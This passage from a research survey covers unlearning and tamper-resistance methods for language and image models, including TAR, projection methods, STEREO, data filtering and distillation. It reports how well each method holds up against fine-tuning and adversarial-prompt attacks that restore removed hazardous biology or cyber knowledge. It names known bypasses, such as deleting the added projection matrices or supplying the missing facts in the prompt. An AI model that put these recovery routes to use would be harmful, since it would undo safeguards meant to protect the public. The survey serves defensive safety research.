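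| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years | Lowest MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

These models resisted fine-tuning with almost no loss of general knowledge, which few other methods have achieved. CIR accounts for 59% to 90% of the improvement, depending on the dataset.

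Xiao and colleagues also report how much accuracy rose during relearning, which overstates MCU's benefit. On WMDP-Cyber, MCU cut the rise from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that difference comes from a higher score before relearning (25.9% instead of 20.2%). MCU's effect can also depend on how many directions it removes. With only two removed, accuracy on WMDP-Bio after relearning was 36.7%, higher than without MCU.

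Under Xiao and colleagues' own formula, relearning also restores the weak directions, only more slowly, so the removal would not count as deletion. But they also argue that the gradients along weak directions largely cancel out across a batch of examples, so longer training might never rebuild them. They did not test MCU against adversarial prompts or rounding.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, instead remove directions from the model's activations as it runs. They insert matrices of the form $P=I-Q^\top Q$ between layers and train only those, about 100,000 parameters. They designed the method for developers who receive one removal request after another. Gradient ascent lowered a model's accuracy on school biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%, but accuracy rose to 44.7% as the model then unlearned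 chemistry and physics.

In a relearning test, Wu and colleagues made a model unlearn questions about genes and traits, then trained it on related biology. After five passes, its accuracy on the unlearned questions was 38.3%, compared with 50.6% for the best alternative. They call the projection irreversible because it discards part of the signal. But the original weights are unchanged, so even if the method resists fine-tuning, anyone who holds the model's files could delete the added matrices and get the base model back.

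### Training against simulated fine-tuning

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, prepares a model for fine-tuning by simulating it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first apply an ordinary removal method and then repeat these steps 750 times:

1. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy on forbidden text for up to 64 steps.
2. They measure how well the copy has recovered.
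3. They change the original weights so that the next copy will recover less.
4. They also train the original to keep its other abilities.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked copy still performs badly on the forbidden text. Computing exactly how a change to the original would alter all 64 steps is too expensive. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, computes the gradient on the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

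When Tamirisa and colleagues used an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewarded high prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertainty in the copy's predictions instead worked throughout the attack.

They then tried up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table compares TAR with RMU, and its last two columns show MMLU accuracy outside the removed subject.

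| Subject | Base model | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | MMLU, base model | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, and a multiple-choice test does not show all the damage. In Che and colleagues' later comparison, TAR resisted tampering best, but the model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the base model. It could still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly but struggled to write fluent text. Tamirisa and colleagues had run MT-Bench only on a version of TAR that trains refusals, which lost less.

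TAR's resistance also depends on the attacks used in its training. It was less consistent against LoRA-style fine-tuning and unusual learning rates, and Tamirisa and colleagues did not design it to resist prompts. When Siddiqui and colleagues added it to edited image classifiers, it provided no extra resistance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison of defenses, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can overcome both TAR and SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

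TAR's objective doesn't require a model to lose the knowledge, because the model can also satisfy it by becoming hard to fine-tune in the ways TAR simulates.

### Training against recovered prompts

STEREO applies the same idea to recovery through inputs. Its first stage searches for adversarial prompts that still produce the erased concept. The second stage fine-tunes the generator so that neither the concept's name nor the prompts found in the search produce the concept. Lu and colleagues call this stage compositional, meaning that it combines the model's responses to several prompts into one training target.

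In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO resisted learned words and hard prompts well but was among the methods that most damaged unrelated concepts. *SuMa* (2025) also finds that STEREO withstands an attack that defeats another robust method, RACE, but lowers image quality. SuMa's own method is designed to reduce that loss of quality by mapping the directions that represent a concept onto those of a close neighbor, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck.

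STEREO resists recovery less broadly than its scores on prompts suggest. The removed concept came back more often when the base model had started the picture, a case that STEREO's search for prompts does not cover. Fine-tuning might also restore the concept, but neither Liu and Zhang nor Suriyakumar and colleagues included STEREO in their fine-tuning tests.

### Models that never saw the material

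The most direct way to prevent recovery is to keep the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with language models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used another model to list terms from the WMDP-Bio forget set and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

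The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens from the forget set. That is over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training withstood. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid Circuit Breakers, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

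O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. The researchers expect the shortage of good training text to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use biology knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to the filtering largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together.

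Filtering removes facts from a model but not the ability to read and apply them. A company that hosts its own model could use this ability by connecting the model to a library of sensitive papers for approved researchers and withholding the library from everyone else. With a published model, anyone who has the missing facts can supply them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real material, but the false documents often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models focus more on biology and helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions.

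### Copying an edited model into a fresh one

Filtering training data can't remove a capability from a model that has already been trained. Distillation can be used instead. It trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the first model's predictions.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with two small language models, one that had learned English and Korean and another, which served as the ideal, that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a student with random starting weights to match those predictions.

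All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the student took about as long as the English-only model. The same happened with arithmetic, where the material to forget was multiplication and division. Comparing the models' outputs, even against those of a perfect reference, could not have revealed this difference.

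In practice, a developer has no such reference to imitate, so Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary removal method first and then distilled the edited model into a student with random initial weights. The student again relearned much more slowly than the edited model. Anything it knew about Korean had to come from the edited model's predictions or the text used to obtain them. Results were worse when the edited model had kept more of the unwanted skill or lost more of its other skills.

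Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the edited model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise. A larger $\alpha$ damages the copy more, which makes the repair longer and the model more resistant to relearning. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train that model.

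The results were less clear on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and found that it slowed relearning, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. They blame the short repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. They also left out the noise in this experiment and only multiplied every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 would reverse that step, so any deletion must have happened during the repair.

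### A control for prompts and for fine-tuning

Most recovery tests on large language models lack a comparison model without the removed knowledge, and filtered models can serve as one. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models together with an unfiltered one of the same design. A tester can unlearn biology from the unfiltered model, run the same recovery test on it and on a filtered model, and compare the gains. The filtered model's gain shows how much the training text or the optimized prompt contributes by itself, so the comparison works for recovery through either weights or inputs.

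O'Brien and colleagues found that optimized changes to the activations were surprisingly effective on the filtered models when the questions were multiple-choice, but not when the models had to judge each answer separately. The attacks probably led the models to exploit the format. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model could in principle rise from 25% to 46% without using any biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

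The control is imperfect because a keyword filter misses some relevant documents and removes some harmless ones, and a model can infer some facts from general biology. The unfiltered model is also fairly weak, since training stopped once it reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio.

### What developers disclosed

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said they filtered harmful material from their training data. None explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

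There was also little evidence that developers tested their models by fine-tuning them. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no attempts to tamper with the models before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed.
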